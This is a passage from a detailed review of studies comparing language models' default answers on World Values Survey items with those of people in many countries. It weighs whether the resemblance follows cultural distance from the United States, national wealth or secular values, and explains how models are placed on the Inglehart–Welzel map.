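The higher a country scored on any of the five measures, the closer GPT's default answers were to those of its people. This is a gradient across many countries, though it uses different measures from the scale of cultural distance from the United States.

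The five scores are correlated, since rich countries also tend to have more schooling and more industry. When Qi and colleagues put all five into one regression, only income and the Western label remained statistically significant, with standardized coefficients of −0.47 and −0.32. The negative signs mean that richer countries and Western countries tended to be closer to GPT. The evidence for the Western label is weak (p = .047), and the regression combines default answers with answers from country prompting.

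Qi and colleagues also report that GPT represented East Asia and Russia relatively well. That result comes entirely from country prompting, so it doesn't show that GPT's default answers resemble those of Japanese or Russian people.

### Eight models and 66 countries

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) ran the broadest test of newer models in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. They put 144 wave 7 items in English to eight models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and compared the results with answers from 66 countries and territories.

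Liu and colleagues showed the models five examples, then had them write out a percentage for every option instead of choosing one. This produces a full answer distribution even when a model's internal probabilities are extreme or a company keeps them hidden. But it may also change the task, because a set of percentages looks more like an estimate of how a population would answer than like an opinion. The results may therefore partly show which people a model describes when nobody names a country.

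The format also makes the models look much closer to people. GPT-5 had the highest average similarity over all countries, 0.862. Similarity is 1 minus the rescaled Wasserstein distance, so its average distance was about 0.14. Wedgwood and colleagues took one answer per question and found an average distance of about 0.34 for GPT-5.4 on a similar measure. The questions and countries differ, but most of the gap probably comes from scoring one answer instead of a distribution.

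The main paper ranks countries only for DeepSeek-R1. The United States comes first with a similarity of 0.897, and Egypt comes last with 0.786. These correspond to distances of 0.10 and 0.21, so the mismatch with Egyptians is about twice as large as with Americans. Canada is also in the top six, while Jordan, Libya, Myanmar, Bangladesh and China join Egypt in the bottom six. Liu and colleagues report that the other models show a similar pattern.

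Liu and colleagues did not use cultural distance either, but their ranking fits the American scale well at both ends, with Canada near the top and Jordan and Egypt near the bottom.

They also give default scores from every model for two countries, Germany and China, which are at 0.080 and 0.150 on the American scale. Here are five of the models:

| Model | Similarity to Germany | Similarity to China | Difference |
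|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.799 | 0.782 | 0.018 |
| GPT-4 | 0.847 | 0.815 | 0.032 |
| GPT-5 | 0.883 | 0.835 | 0.048 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.854 | 0.817 | 0.037 |

All eight models, including those from Chinese companies, are closer to Germans than to Chinese people. GPT-5 is closer to both populations than GPT-3.5 was, but the improvement is larger for Germans. A newer model can therefore match both populations better and still be more skewed toward one of them. The differences are small, and two countries are too few to show that this happened in general.

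Some countries don't follow this order. For DeepSeek-R1, Chile comes second, Slovakia third and Mongolia fourth, all ahead of Canada. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned about Slovakia and Mongolia indirectly, through regional media or text in related languages, but their own data point to a simpler explanation.

The researchers averaged the answer distributions of all the countries and scored this "average human" against each country, as if it were another model. The average human is even closer to Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia than DeepSeek-R1 is. People there apparently give answers near the middle of world opinion, so a model without strong leanings would resemble them too. A high similarity score can mean that a country's answers are typical, rather than that the model leans towards that country in particular.

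DeepSeek-R1 resembles Americans about as closely as the average human does, so its top score is not evidence that the model is especially American. Compared with the average human, though, it is closer to some other developed countries and further from most of the rest, particularly developing countries such as Egypt, Libya and Myanmar.

Finally, Liu and colleagues compared the models with three waves of the WVS, using 75 items that all three have in common. The models matched the answers of 2017–2022 better than those of 2005–2009 or 2010–2014. The American scale comes from the two earlier waves, so a recalculated correlation should ideally use new distances as well as new models. (The countries taking part also change from wave to wave, which could account for some of the difference.)

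### A few countries at a time

Smaller comparisons can show a gap between the United States and other countries, but not a gradient. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3.1 to answer as "an average person" and measured its distance from people in six countries. On the study's scale, the distance was 52 for the United States, 153 for France, 154 for Iran, 168 for India, 252 for Japan and 258 for China. The United States is clearly the nearest, but France is about as far away as Iran, which is hard to explain by a general Western lean.

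*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) includes a human baseline. On a questionnaire about morality, Chinese participants' answers were, on average, slightly more like those of Americans than like those of other Chinese participants. The models leaned toward Americans far more strongly, wherever their makers were based. But a small lean in a model would not mean much, since Chinese participants also leaned slightly toward Americans by this measure.

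All the scores so far are averages over many questions, and the nearest country can change from one question to the next. Johnson's 2026 thesis looks at single questions, but its results are for two sizes of Google's PaLM in 2022. They are older than those in *Which Humans?* and cannot show whether the pattern holds in newer models.

Johnson chose about twenty WVS items and about ten countries, among them Nigeria, Iran, Vietnam, Russia, France and the United States. PaLM tended to favor certain phrases, such as "very important", whatever the question. To correct for this, Johnson measured how much probability the model gave each phrase without a substantive question, and divided it out. Johnson then compared the corrected probabilities with each country's answer distribution, mainly using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which becomes large when a model gives almost no probability to an answer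 that many people choose.

PaLM was closest to Americans on abortion, belief in hell, and whether freedom matters more than security. On whether people would object to homosexual neighbors, it was closest to Russians and Vietnamese and furthest from the Dutch. In the discussion, Johnson nevertheless lists attitudes to homosexuality among the subjects on which PaLM leaned American, which doesn't fit this result. When Johnson combined ten items to place PaLM on the Inglehart–Welzel map, it was near Spain and Luxembourg.

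These results are all for PaLM, so there is no single answer to which country it resembles. The answer also depends on which countries are compared. The item comparisons did not include Spain or Luxembourg, and the country nearest to PaLM among ten may well not be the nearest among sixty.

### Advice instead of survey answers

Multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to ordinary conversation. *Calibrated to Whom?* cites a 2024 study by Röttger and colleagues in which models answered differently when they could respond in their own words. Jeripity Venkata (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* by asking models for advice.

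Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each responded to ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or to leave aging parents for a job abroad. Two other language models rated every response from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then compared the ratings with ten countries' WVS averages, rescaled to the same scale.

Across 840 responses, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey averages. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India, but for Japan the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than the survey average. Jeripity Venkata also tested whether countries with more individualist survey answers got more individualist advice. The rank correlations, between .37 and .42 depending on the model, were not statistically significant with only ten countries.

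Most of these are not default answers, because only the American version used English with no mention of a country. For the others, nearly every prompt was in the local language, named the country, or did both.

The survey side of the comparison has a more serious problem, because only one of the five items, the one on religion, measures what its label suggests. Jeripity Venkata uses item Q45 for attitudes to divorce, but Johnson's list of items shows that in wave 7 Q45 asks whether greater respect for authority would be a good or a bad thing. The study therefore compares advice about an arranged marriage with people's views on respect for authority. It uses Q71 for attitudes to authority and Q75 for women's careers, but Wedgwood and colleagues group both items under trust in institutions. They group Q31, the item for obedience, under gender equality.

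The rescaling also looks wrong. Japan scores exactly 5 on two items. Under the method Jeripity Venkata describes, this would require every Japanese respondent to have given the most extreme answer.

The differences between countries also come almost entirely from the survey averages. The published ratings average 3.9 for the advice to Nigerians and 3.7 for the advice to Japanese users, while the survey averages are 2.1 and 4.1. With such similar advice, Nigeria was bound to have a large positive gap and Japan a negative one. Jeripity Venkata takes the Japanese result as a sign that the models have learned an outdated stereotype of Japan, but the result can be explained without one.

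The same calculation gives a gap of about 0.65 for the United States, not much below the overall average, so the advice was more individualist than even Americans' survey answers. The gap is about 1.2 for both Russia and China, larger than for India, although the abstract lists Nigeria and India as having the largest gaps. By the study's own figures, the size of the gap does not clearly follow distance from the United States.

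The remaining, narrower finding is that the advice was on the individualist side of the scale for users from every country except India, where it was roughly balanced. Even this depends on ratings by two language models that agreed only moderately (a correlation of .58) and may share the individualist lean they were rating.

### Do models match any population at all?

The comparisons so far were meant to show which population a model resembles most. In *Machine Bias*, Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) doubt that there is a stable answer. They concluded that models cannot stand in for people in opinion research. On each topic, the models' answers were strongly biased and varied little, and the bias changed at random between topics.

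In an earlier version of the paper, Boelaert and the same coauthors contrast this "machine bias" with "representativity", the theory that models can represent the population's opinions, and "social bias", the theory that they favor the opinions of particular groups. If Boelaert and colleagues are right, a model may answer like one group on one question and like a completely different group on the next.

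Several results above fit this description. PaLM's nearest country changed from question to question, and Anthropic's model gave almost no probability to two answers, one chosen by about 31 percent of Americans and the other by about 41 percent. DeepSeek-R1's similarity to low-ranking countries also varied more across questions than its similarity to high-ranking ones.

But completely random bias should mostly cancel out over many questions, so it would be surprising for eight models from several companies all to be closer to Germans than to Chinese people, or for GPT's similarity to people to decline so steadily across 49 countries. Random errors could still favor countries whose people give middling answers, but a skew toward some developed countries remains in Liu and colleagues' comparison with the average human, which allows for this.

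Both findings can be true at once. Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of being closer to Americans than to Egyptians on any given question. Predicting the more American answer to a single question would be wrong 40 percent of the time. But over 144 independent questions, the model would be closer to Americans on a majority of them about 99 percent of the time. A similarity score can therefore be reliable as an average but still poorly predict a model's answer to any particular question.

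Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, found that ChatGPT's values differed from those of the average American. Americans can still be the population nearest to ChatGPT, as the outlier result in *Which Humans?* showed.

### Which models the evidence covers

Wedgwood and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest models with any WVS results. They report the average distance between the models' default answers and people's answers, but don't rank countries by it. Their results from another prompt, which asks the model to predict how someone from a given country would answer, give only indirect evidence about whether the pattern holds.

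With that prompt, GPT-5.4's answers moved an average of 0.114 closer to those of people in three Arab countries, but only 0.025 closer to those of Americans and 0.010 closer to those of Britons. The answers of Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model, moved slightly away from those of Americans, Britons and French-speaking Canadians. The default answers were probably close to those of these populations already, which left little room for improvement. The models may also be worse at predicting what distinguishes these countries.

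Placements on the Inglehart–Welzel map also suggest a Western lean. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), all ten models that had a usable position were on the self-expression half of the map. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, the "typical person" answers fell among those of Catholic Europe.

The evidence is therefore more recent for some claims than for others. The correlation with cultural distance has been tested only up to GPT-3.5. Rankings of dozens of countries exist for models as recent as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2026, there are only averages and indirect evidence. Their makers have since released other models, which don't appear to have been compared with the WVS.

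| Study | Design | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Atari and colleagues | GPT-3.5; 65 countries, 49 of them with a cultural distance | Gradient: similarity falls with cultural distance from the United States |
| Durmus and colleagues | One Anthropic model; world map of similarity scores | Closest to the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America; no gradient measured |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Instruct; 64 countries scored on the five parts of WEIRD | Gradient: similarity rises with each of the five |
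| Liu and colleagues | Eight models up to GPT-5; 66 countries ranked by similarity | For DeepSeek-R1, the United States first and Egypt last, with Slovakia and Mongolia out of order |
| Johnson | PaLM (2022); about ten countries, item by item | The nearest country changes with the item |
| *The American Ghost in the Machine* | DeepSeek-V3.1; six countries | Gap: the United States much the nearest, France level with Iran |
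| Jeripity Venkata | Three models' advice; ten countries, mostly with a language or country cue | Gap: individualist advice nearly everywhere, but an unreliable comparison with the survey |
| Boelaert and colleagues | Models as stand-ins for survey respondents, topic by topic | Strong bias that changes at random between topics |

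## Is it distance from the United States that matters, or wealth and secular values?

The −.70 correlation between similarity and distance from the United States fits more than one description of GPT's answers. The answers may be American, so that the match weakens as countries become less like the United States. They may be typical of rich, highly developed countries. Or they may express secular, self-expressive values, which favor autonomy and tolerance over religion and authority, and so match best wherever people hold those values. These descriptions lead to similar predictions for most countries, so they are hard to tell apart. The predictions differ more for the United States itself, because Americans are unusually religious for people in a rich country.

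### Wealth is the stronger predictor

Atari and colleagues correlated their similarity scores with three measures of development as well as with cultural distance:

| Country measure | Correlation with similarity to GPT | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index | .85 | 72% |
| GDP per head (logarithm) | .85 | 72% |
| Share of people using the internet | .69 | 48% |
| Cultural distance from the United States | −.70 | 49% |

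They presented the development figures as a check on their main result. If GPT resembles people in rich, developed and connected countries, these correlations should be positive, and they are. But the two highest are also clearly stronger than the correlation with cultural distance. (They aren't independent of each other, since the United Nations calculates the Human Development Index from income, schooling and life expectancy.)

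The last column is the square of the correlation. A share of 72 percent means that a straight line based on GDP per head predicts the similarity scores with squared errors 72 percent smaller than guessing the average score for every country would. It doesn't mean that wealth causes 72 percent of the resemblance. The shares also can't be added together, because 72 and 49 make 121 percent. They must overlap by at least 21 points, since richer countries also tend to be culturally closer to the United States.

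How much distance adds to wealth depends on how strongly the two are correlated. Let *a* be the correlation of similarity with wealth (.85), *b* its correlation with closeness to the United States (.70, the distance figure with its sign reversed), and *c* the correlation between wealth and closeness. The share of variation that both predictors explain together is

R² = (a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²)

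The main text of *Which Humans?* doesn't give *c*, but one can try out some values:

| Correlation between wealth and closeness (*c*) | Explained by both | Added by closeness to wealth | Added by wealth to closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| .4 | 88% | 15 points | 39 points |
| .6 | 78% | 6 points | 29 points |
| .8 | 72% | 0 points | 23 points |

Wealth adds more in every row because its own correlation is higher. Closeness to the United States adds between nothing and a useful amount, depending on the row. The true value of *c* is probably in the middle. Muthukrishna and colleagues report a correlation of −.50 between the American scale and an index of freedom from corruption, on which rich countries usually score well.

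The comparison isn't quite fair to cultural distance, though. Only 49 countries have a value on the American scale, while the development correlations may cover all 65. If both sets of figures came from the same 49 countries and *c* were .6, a difference as large as the one between .85 and .70 would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time. That is some, but not overwhelming, evidence that wealth is the better predictor.

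### How could wealth matter at all?

GPT's similarity scores compare its survey answers with those of people in each country, so a country's GDP can't raise its score directly. Either people in rich countries give answers more like GPT's, or rich countries have some other advantage, such as producing more of the text that models learn from. In the first case, wealth and values are not really competing explanations. Inglehart's theory, for instance, holds that economic security leads people to put more weight on self-expression and autonomy.

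*Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) found that distance from the United States is linked to wealth and secular values. In WVS data from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, countries with similar GDP per head held similar values throughout. Over the same period, rich Western countries moved away from the rest of the world, most sharply on tolerance and self-expression. When the WVS first surveyed each country, 39 percent of Australians and 32 percent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in children. In the most recent surveys, 18 percent of Australians and 49 percent of Pakistanis did. A model that gives typical Australian answers to such questions will therefore give answers close to those of rich Western countries, whether or not it has any particular connection with wealth.

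Answers to some WVS questions also depend more on conditions in a country than on values. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* gives the example of a question about confidence in governmental organizations such as the police. GPT-3.5 chose "quite a lot", as did 60 percent of Germans and 31 percent of Libyans. Libyans may value good policing just as highly but have less of it. Such questions probably raise the correlation with development without showing that GPT holds the values of rich countries.

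Models may also have more information about rich countries. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) tests this more directly by asking models to predict opinion in each country instead of giving default answers. The errors were smaller in richer countries, but GDP per head accounted for only 11 to 27 percent of the variation, depending on the model, far below the 72 percent for GPT's default answers. The questions and models differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that having more information doesn't fully explain why GPT's default answers resemble those of people in rich countries.

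### Several predictors at once

Qi and colleagues ran a regression that estimates what each of the five parts of WEIRD contributes while the others stay constant. This is the closest thing to a test of the rival descriptions. Only income and the Western label had significant effects of their own, and income had the larger effect. The coefficients for democracy (−0.13), education (−0.12) and industry (0.01) were much smaller. A standard check found no serious problem with overlap between the predictors.

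Of two countries with the same income, GPT tended to be closer to the Western one, which is weak evidence against a purely economic account. But the regression's Western label gives Sweden, Spain and the United States the same value, so it can't show whether GPT is close to the United States in particular or to Western countries in general. The regression also includes neither cultural distance from the United States nor a direct measure of secular or self-expressive values.

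Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia got a different result in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*. They ranked countries by the similarity of people's answers to those of five models, and compared this ranking with each part of WEIRD separately, using Kendall's rank correlation:

| Part of WEIRD | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-3 | BLOOM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | .28 | .25 | .23 | .11 | .14 |
| Educated | .24 | .25 | .26 | .16 | .20 |
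| Industrialized | .15 | .17 | .17 | .13 | .11 |
| Rich | .17 | .16 | .18 | .15 | .17 |
| Democratic | .42 | .40 | .38 | .30 | .30 |

Here democracy has the highest correlations and wealth some of the lowest. Kendall's correlation is usually lower than Pearson's, but this explains only part of the disagreement. For normally distributed data, a Kendall's correlation of .17 corresponds to a Pearson's correlation of about .26, still far below the .85 that Atari and colleagues found for log GDP. The studies' different measures of similarity are a more likely reason. Zhou and colleagues compared whole answer distributions and ignored the order of the options, whereas Atari and colleagues correlated average answers.

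The table also understates how strongly the Western label is related to the ranking. A country is either Western or not, so many countries tie, and these ties limit Kendall's correlation to about .7 even if all the Western countries are at one end of the ranking. For GPT-3.5, the label's correlation of .28 is therefore closer in strength to democracy's .42 than it looks.

Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, object to splitting WEIRD into its letters. They write that they know of no theoretical or empirical justification for it, and they recommend CFST or another measure of culture instead. The group includes Muthukrishna and the three psychologists who coined the label. Their objection is a good reason not to treat the five letters as a theory of culture, but a weaker reason to ignore the income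 result, because income per head is a good variable whatever one thinks of the acronym.

*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) reports that, with country prompting, most models portray a country's people more accurately if the country is rich, uses the internet heavily, or scores high on individualism and indulgence. These are again separate correlations, and they give some support to both the wealth and the values explanations.

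In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to answer Hofstede's questionnaire as an average person from each of 20 countries. Cultural alignment correlated strongly with a country's total GDP and with the amount of web content in its main language. However, the United States was so far ahead of the other 19 countries on alignment and web content that it may account for much of the correlation by itself. Egypt scored 0.80 and Portugal 0.62, which neither wealth nor distance from the United States would predict.

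The scoring method used by Sukiennik and colleagues partly explains this. They noticed that the models gave middling answers for every country, so India, whose people's answers are near the average, appeared to be the best match. To correct for this, they divided each country's distance from the average by the models' error. The resulting score favors countries with distinctive answers, so it is weak evidence of which populations a model resembles by default.

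### Would GPT resemble Zambians more than Swedes?

The descriptions can be separated by comparing countries for which they lead to opposite predictions. On the American scale, Zambia (0.083) and India (0.093) are nearer to the United States than Sweden (0.115) or Norway (0.124). GPT should therefore answer more like Zambians than like Swedes if only distance from the United States mattered, but much more like Swedes if wealth or secular, self-expressive values mattered.

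The data behind the −.70 correlation can't answer this question because they leave out the countries most likely to contradict an explanation based on distance alone. Zambia, Sweden and Norway did not take part in wave 7 of the WVS (the European Values Study surveyed the two Nordic countries instead), and India's answers came out after *Which Humans?*. Including these countries would probably weaken the correlation.

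Some of the countries that Atari and colleagues name are about equally far from the United States but differ greatly in how close they are to GPT. Andorra is the same distance from the United States as Sweden, at 0.115, and is among the countries closest to GPT. Ethiopia, at 0.130, and Kyrgyzstan, at 0.132, are only slightly further from the United States, yet they are among the furthest from GPT. Distance from the United States can hardly explain such a large contrast, but wealth and values both can, since Andorra is a rich European country and Ethiopia is a poor and very religious one.

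Comparing Uruguay and Singapore helps to separate the effect of values from those of wealth and distance. In the cluster analysis, Uruguay and the United States are GPT's nearest neighbors, and Singapore is outside the nearest group. Distance and wealth would both predict that GPT is closer to Singapore, which is the third-closest country to the United States on the American scale (0.038, compared with 0.084 for Uruguay) and several times richer per head than Uruguay. Uruguay is probably the most secular country in Latin America, so the result fits the values account best. However, this is only one pair of countries, and a country's position in a cluster analysis depends partly on the other countries in its group.

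Tao, Viberg and colleagues come closest to testing this directly in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. They found that GPT models' default answers resembled those of people in English-speaking countries and in Protestant European countries such as Sweden and Norway. But they placed the models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, whose two axes measure secular and self-expressive values. Swedes and Zambians are far apart on these values, and the map leaves out most of the other subjects on which Zambians may resemble Americans.

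Mongolia's high rank for DeepSeek-R1 doesn't fit the wealth explanation. It suggests another way to describe the gradient, which is that models resemble countries whose people give typical answers.

### What a distance from one country leaves out

Each country's answers form a point in a space with one dimension per survey question. Muthukrishna and colleagues compare their scale of cultural distance from the United States to geographic distance. Colombia and the United Kingdom are similarly far from the United States geographically, but far from each other. Colombia and Sweden are similarly far from the United States culturally, but 0.261 apart on the same scale.

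Suppose the United States is at 0 on a line, Sweden at 1 and Colombia at −1. A model at 0.5 would be equally close to Americans and Swedes, and three times as far from Colombians. Sweden and Colombia are the same distance from the United States, so that distance can't predict the model's greater similarity to Swedes. If many countries lie on Colombia's side and few on Sweden's, the model's similarity to a country will still tend to fall with that country's distance from the United States, and the correlation will look like evidence for an American model.

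The United States is also fairly central in this space. The published tables give distances from both the United States and China for 78 other countries. Of these, 61 are closer to the United States, 14 are closer to China, and three are tied. A model that gave middling answers would tend to resemble countries near the center more than those at the edge, and part of this pattern would show up as a decline in resemblance with distance from the United States.

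CFST also depends on how much people within a country disagree. If 45 percent of people say yes in one country and 55 percent in another, CFST is 0.010. If the figures are 85 and 95 percent, the gap is the same but CFST is 0.028, because there is less disagreement within each country. Countries with varied answers therefore tend to get smaller distances. The American scale correlates strongly (−.71 to −.81) with three measures of how much answers vary within a country. This may be one reason Zambia appears so close to the United States. The similarity scores in *Which Humans?* use only averages, so variation within a country doesn't affect them in the same way.

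Distance from Canada or Britain might predict similarity to GPT better than distance from the United States does. Scales measured from other English-speaking countries correlate strongly with the American one, but not strongly enough to rule this out. The Canadian scale correlates with the American one at .94. If similarity to GPT correlates at −.70 with distance from the United States, its correlation with distance from Canada over the same countries could be anywhere from −.41 to −.90. For Britain, whose scale correlates with the American one at .83, the range is −.18 to −.98.

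### Shared questions and older data

One objection is that the correlation is circular, because both variables are calculated using WVS data. If GPT answered every question exactly like the average American, a country's distance from the United States and its similarity to GPT would measure the same gap, and a strong negative correlation would be almost guaranteed. In that case, the 49 countries would not each provide separate confirmation of the finding.

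An earlier version of Muthukrishna and colleagues' paper showed that the American scale predicts how much people value obedience and creativity. They removed these results because the two measures, like the scale itself, came from WVS questions. Some of the results they kept come from outside any survey. People in countries further from the United States donate less blood and are less likely to return a lost wallet, so the scale measures more than how people fill in one questionnaire.

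For GPT, the development figures are the best reply to the charge. GDP, internet use and the Human Development Index don't draw on the WVS, so shared questions can't explain why they correlate with similarity about as strongly as cultural distance does, or more strongly. Poor translation still might, if it is more common in poorer countries.

Researchers could remove the overlap by measuring distance on a random half of the questions and similarity on the other half. They would lose little precision, since half the questions give nearly the same scale as all of them. The split would not remove errors that affect a country's whole sample, such as those caused by interviewing mostly city dwellers. To avoid sharing those errors between the two measures, researchers would have to calculate similarity from a different survey, such as Pew's.

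The age of the American scale's data is probably a less serious problem. Jackson and Medvedev report that, on the items where countries moved apart most, most of the divergence happened by wave 5, the earlier of the two waves behind the scale, and the gaps then leveled off. Individual countries may still have moved since then, and outdated distances would usually weaken the correlation with similarity. This alone could explain some of GDP's advantage over cultural distance.

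### A test with other reference countries

*Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries* (White and Muthukrishna, 2026) calculated more recent distances by applying CFST to WVS answers from 2005 to 2022, covering 268,992 people in 95 countries. It also used several reference countries, which no study of language models appears to have done. More educated people were culturally closer than less educated people to English-speaking and Western European countries, but not significantly closer to China, Russia or India.

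Income did not show the same pattern as education. Qi and colleagues found that income mattered and education didn't, but they compared countries with each other, while White and Muthukrishna compared people within countries, so the results don't necessarily conflict. A rich country can have different values from a poor one even if rich and poor people within each country have similar values. In an article from the London School of Economics, Muthukrishna attributes the education result to the Western origins of school systems around the world.

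A similar analysis of a language model would start with its similarity scores for as many countries as possible, including Sweden, Norway, Zambia and India. Researchers could then calculate each country's distance from every other country and see which set of distances best predicts the scores. If distance from the Netherlands or Uruguay predicted them better than distance from the United States, "American" would be the wrong name for the gradient. Adding each country's distance from the world average as a predictor would show how much of the pattern is due to some countries giving more typical answers than others.

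A regression could then include income, distance from the best reference country, and scores for secular and self-expressive values. With only 60 or 70 countries and predictors that overlap so much, the estimates would be imprecise, and a few unusual countries like Singapore and Uruguay would strongly influence them. Even with precise estimates, a finding that income stops mattering once values are included could mean either that income is irrelevant or that it is the reason people hold those values.

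## Where do models land on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map?

The Inglehart–Welzel map plots each country as a point according to its people's values. The horizontal axis runs from survival values on the left to self-expression values on the right, and the vertical axis runs from traditional values at the bottom to secular-rational values at the top. If models resemble people with secular, self-expressive values, they should appear toward the upper right.

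The map can't fully separate values from wealth, though. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), populations move from the lower left to the upper right as they become richer and better educated and live longer. The map also uses only ten items from the survey, whose questionnaire has about 250 questions according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *World Values Survey* page.

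### The ten items

Inglehart published an early version of the map in 1997. He and the political scientist Christian Welzel revised it in 2005 and gave the axes their current names. Five items belong mainly to each axis:

| Item | Possible answers | Axis |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Four grades, from very happy to not at all happy | Horizontal |
| Trust in people | Most can be trusted, or one must be very careful | Horizontal |
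| Signing a petition | Have done, might do, would never do | Horizontal |
| Homosexuality | 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable) | Horizontal |
| Postmaterialism | The two most important of four national goals | Horizontal |
| Importance of God | 1 (not at all) to 10 (very important) | Vertical |
| Abortion | 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable) | Vertical |
| National pride | Four grades, from very proud to not at all proud | Vertical |
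| Greater respect for authority | A good thing, don't mind, a bad thing | Vertical |
| Autonomy | Up to five of eleven qualities for children to learn | Vertical |

Two of these items combine several choices into an index. For postmaterialism, the four goals are keeping order, giving people more say in government, fighting rising prices and protecting free speech. People who choose order and prices get the lowest score, people who choose more say and free speech get the highest, and everyone else is in between. The autonomy index adds a point each for independence and determination and subtracts a point each for religious faith and obedience. The other seven qualities don't affect the score.

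*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a person at the survival end of the axis as someone who puts security before self-expression, is not very happy, thinks homosexuality is never justifiable and would not sign a petition. The axis therefore measures living conditions and political habits as well as tolerance.

### From individual answers to a point for each country

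Yan Tao, Olga Viberg, Ryan Baker and René Kizilcec rebuilt the map for *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, following the World Values Survey Association's published instructions. They began with 393,536 sets of answers from the Integrated Values Surveys (IVS), collected between 2005 and 2022 in 112 countries and territories.

The first step is to standardize the answers to each item by subtracting the average answer of all respondents and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread. Each standardized answer shows how many standard deviations the original answer is above or below the average.

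The second step is a principal component analysis, the technique Atari and colleagues used to check whether GPT was an outlier. The map keeps only the first two components.

Before rotation, the two components are hard to name because each mixes items about religion, tolerance, trust and politics. A varimax rotation fixes this by turning the two axes together, like graph paper under a fixed set of dots, until most items have a large weight on one axis and a small weight on the other. This doesn't change the distances between the dots or the total variation that the two axes capture.

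The third step converts each respondent's two component scores, PC1 and PC2, to the scale of the published map:

x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

The larger multiplier stretches the horizontal axis by about 12 percent relative to the vertical one, so the same difference in component scores adds slightly more distance on the self-expression axis than on the secularity axis.

The last step is to average the coordinates of all respondents in each national survey, then average the surveys for each country. The point for a country surveyed several times between 2005 and 2022 therefore combines older and newer answers.

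Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Egypt have no point on the map because each lacked valid answers to at least one of the ten questions. This leaves 107 countries. Comparisons on the map therefore leave out Egypt, the country furthest from the United States on the American scale.

The two components capture 39 percent of the variation in people's answers. Ten unrelated items would give about 20 percent, so the axes pick up real patterns, but they miss most of the differences between individuals. The World Values Survey's claim that human belief systems "boil down to" these two dimensions is easier to defend for countries than for people, because averaging each country's answers removes most of the disagreement within it. Inglehart and Welzel report that two dimensions explain more than 70 percent of the variation between countries on the ten items.

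(The published maps also show colored regions such as "Protestant Europe" and "Confucian". The Institute for Futures Studies warns that people draw these maps by hand and that they are approximate, so distances should come from the coordinates and not from the picture.)

### How ten answers become a model's position

To place a model on the map, Tao and colleagues began each prompt with "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question". They then gave the item and its answer options, and told the model to reply without reasons. They asked for an average human's answer instead of the model's own opinion but didn't specify a country, so the results are default answers.

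They repeated this with nine other descriptions, including "a typical person", "an individual" and "a world citizen". The temperature was 0, so only the wording varied.

Each answer then goes through the same calculation as a person's. The averages, standard deviations and weights come from the human data, so the model's answers don't affect the axes. The model's point is the average of the results over the ten wordings.

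Here is the horizontal half of the calculation for an invented model, with invented but plausible human figures. Higher numbers always mean more self-expression.

| Item | Model's answer | Human average | Standard deviation | Standardized answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness (1 to 4) | 3 | 3.1 | 0.7 | −0.14 |
| Trust (0 or 1) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.74 |
| Petition (1 to 3) | 2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
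| Homosexuality (1 to 10) | 8 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 1.18 |
| Postmaterialism (1 to 3) | 2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.33 |

For simplicity, this example assumes that these five items have equal weights on this axis and the other five have none. If the two axes share the 39 percent equally, each weight is about 0.32. The standardized answers add up to 3.36, so PC1 is 0.32 × 3.36, or about 1.08. The horizontal coordinate is then 1.81 × 1.08 + 0.38, or about 2.3, well into the self-expression half.

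If the model instead answers the two-option trust question by choosing "one must be very careful with people", and nothing else changes, its standardized answer on trust falls from 1.74 to −0.58. This one change lowers its coordinate by more than one map unit, from 2.3 to about 1.0. Because people within a country disagree, a country's average never swings like this, which is also one reason a model can land beyond every country.

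Other studies build the map differently. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), which uses country prompting to study cultural change, assigns each item to one axis in advance. So does *EVALUESTEER* (2025), which sorts individual survey respondents into the map's four quadrants. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* also drops an item for a country unless more than half the respondents answered it in every wave, so countries' positions can depend on different items. Coordinates from separate studies are therefore only roughly comparable, even when the charts look identical.

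### Five GPT models

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* appeared in the journal PNAS Nexus in September 2024, and later studies still use it as their reference. It covers five OpenAI models, from GPT-3, first released in 2020, to GPT-4o, released in May 2024. These are the default distances, in map units, for the four models that answered all ten wordings:

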